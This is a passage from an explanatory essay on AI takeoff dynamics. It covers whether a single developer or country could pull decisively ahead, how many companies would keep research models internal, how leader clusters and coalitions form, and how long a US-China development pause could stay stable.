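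That assumes the follower learns nothing from the leader during those 18 months, and the estimates of returns are uncertain. Chan and colleagues report that research might also run short of compute. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but might if small experiments are good enough. Large training runs also take three months or more, and nobody yet knows how far better methods can shorten them. A three-month run slows the leader and gives a follower who is a few months behind time to respond.

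The growth may be more or less local depending on what AI improves. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. Growth through software alone could stay inside one company, while better chip technology also involves suppliers that rivals share. Growth that includes chip production needs factories, energy and machinery, which favors large countries or groups of countries over any one developer. Forethought expects growth that includes chips to start more gradually than software-only growth, but thinks it could happen even if software improvements soon run out.

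A project might therefore take an early lead through software and lose it once physical production matters more, unless it has used the lead to gain control of production.

### Keeping research models inside the company

If a developer has a model that speeds up AI research and keeps it private instead of selling access, f rises and m falls, but the developer gives up revenue it could have spent on chips.

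Whether a project sells its model or keeps it private could decide whether its lead keeps growing. Suppose selling gives f = 0.4 and m = 0.5, while keeping the model private gives f = 0.6 and m = 0.3. The project would then lose its lead if it sold and extend it if it didn't. But a project that started 10% ahead and didn't sell would take nearly six years to reach twice its follower's knowledge, and it would have to find money for those years.

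Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, including staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether AI companies would release a model that could do AI research. Of those 20, half expected companies to keep it internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

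The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a public release would help competitors. Ten people mentioned limited compute, since a chip that serves a customer can't do research at the same time. One of them suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Six mentioned the danger that the model's abilities would spread, including through distillation.

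On the other side, ten thought financial pressure would push companies to release their models. One startup founder said that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and that investors want to see growing revenue. Seven thought a government might step in, and three doubted that a company could keep its advantage anyway, because of staff movement, spying and independent discovery.

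The study is better evidence about the reasons than about the numbers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found many of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts, and didn't try to get a representative sample. The interviews also took place before AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies.

A company could also compromise by selling a cheaper model distilled from its best one, as one researcher predicted, or by delaying the release of its best model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that have agreed to slow down, and assumes that rivals can see a firm's new abilities only after it deploys them. A longer delay before deployment lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rivals respond, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting.

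### A few leaders

A few companies could pull ahead of everyone else but stay close to one another if they learned from each other much faster than outsiders learned from them. This outcome lies between a single winner and a worldwide advance. With d = 0.5, a leakage rate of 2 between neighboring companies would keep the leader 25% ahead of its neighbors, while a rate of 0.25 across borders would put it at three times the level of foreign rivals. Staff movement makes such a cluster more likely. But Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones on average, so either leakage across borders must be stronger than in this example or Chinese research must be better.

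Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The races could end differently, with one country far ahead of all the others but none of its companies far ahead of the rest. By the definitions used here, this wouldn't be a local takeoff, because several projects would share the lead, but it might look like one to people in other countries.

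In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a country's lead could grow in this way. He thinks that once robots can do physical work, the leading country's economy might grow by tens of percent a year. If it grew by 30% a year for ten years while the others grew by 3%, its size relative to theirs would increase about tenfold. This assumes that other countries couldn't buy or copy the robots during those ten years, but widely used machines would be hard to keep from them for that long.

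A government could also turn several companies into one project by taking them over. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalize any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff. After a takeover, leaks between the companies would no longer matter because they would share everything, and the country's combined chips could give it a bigger lead over foreign rivals than any of the companies had alone.

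Followers can also form coalitions. Kokotajlo thought a coalition would struggle to share AI research while hiding it from the leader, and that a successful one would amount to another large project. He expected two or three coalitions of roughly equal strength. Christiano thought a coalition would look more like today's world economy, with many members trading and nobody in charge.

Policies can make a shared outcome more likely. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centers and the essential parts of chip production across democratic countries, and keeping access to the best AI open to many parties. In the model, spreading out computing and chip production lowers d, and open access lowers f.

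Having several leaders doesn't guarantee caution, however. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), pointed out that a leader whose rivals are close behind can't stop for six months to make its AI safe without losing its lead. He added that openness could help a small group win. If everyone has all the ideas but one, and computing power is plentiful, whoever finds the missing idea could take off alone.

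Leaders could instead agree to move together. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now runs, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause when AI matched top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. The plan relies on each country letting the other see much of its AI research.

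Gan calculates how long such a pause could last. Each country can tolerate the other's secret research only if it would have time to respond, and that time shrinks as both install more chips. In his example, a follower that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years of pause it would need only 5.7 months, even with the same gap in capability. The plan's pause lasts five years, but cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries for only about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, but they suggest that two leaders who agreed to stay level could still find it harder each month to trust the agreement.
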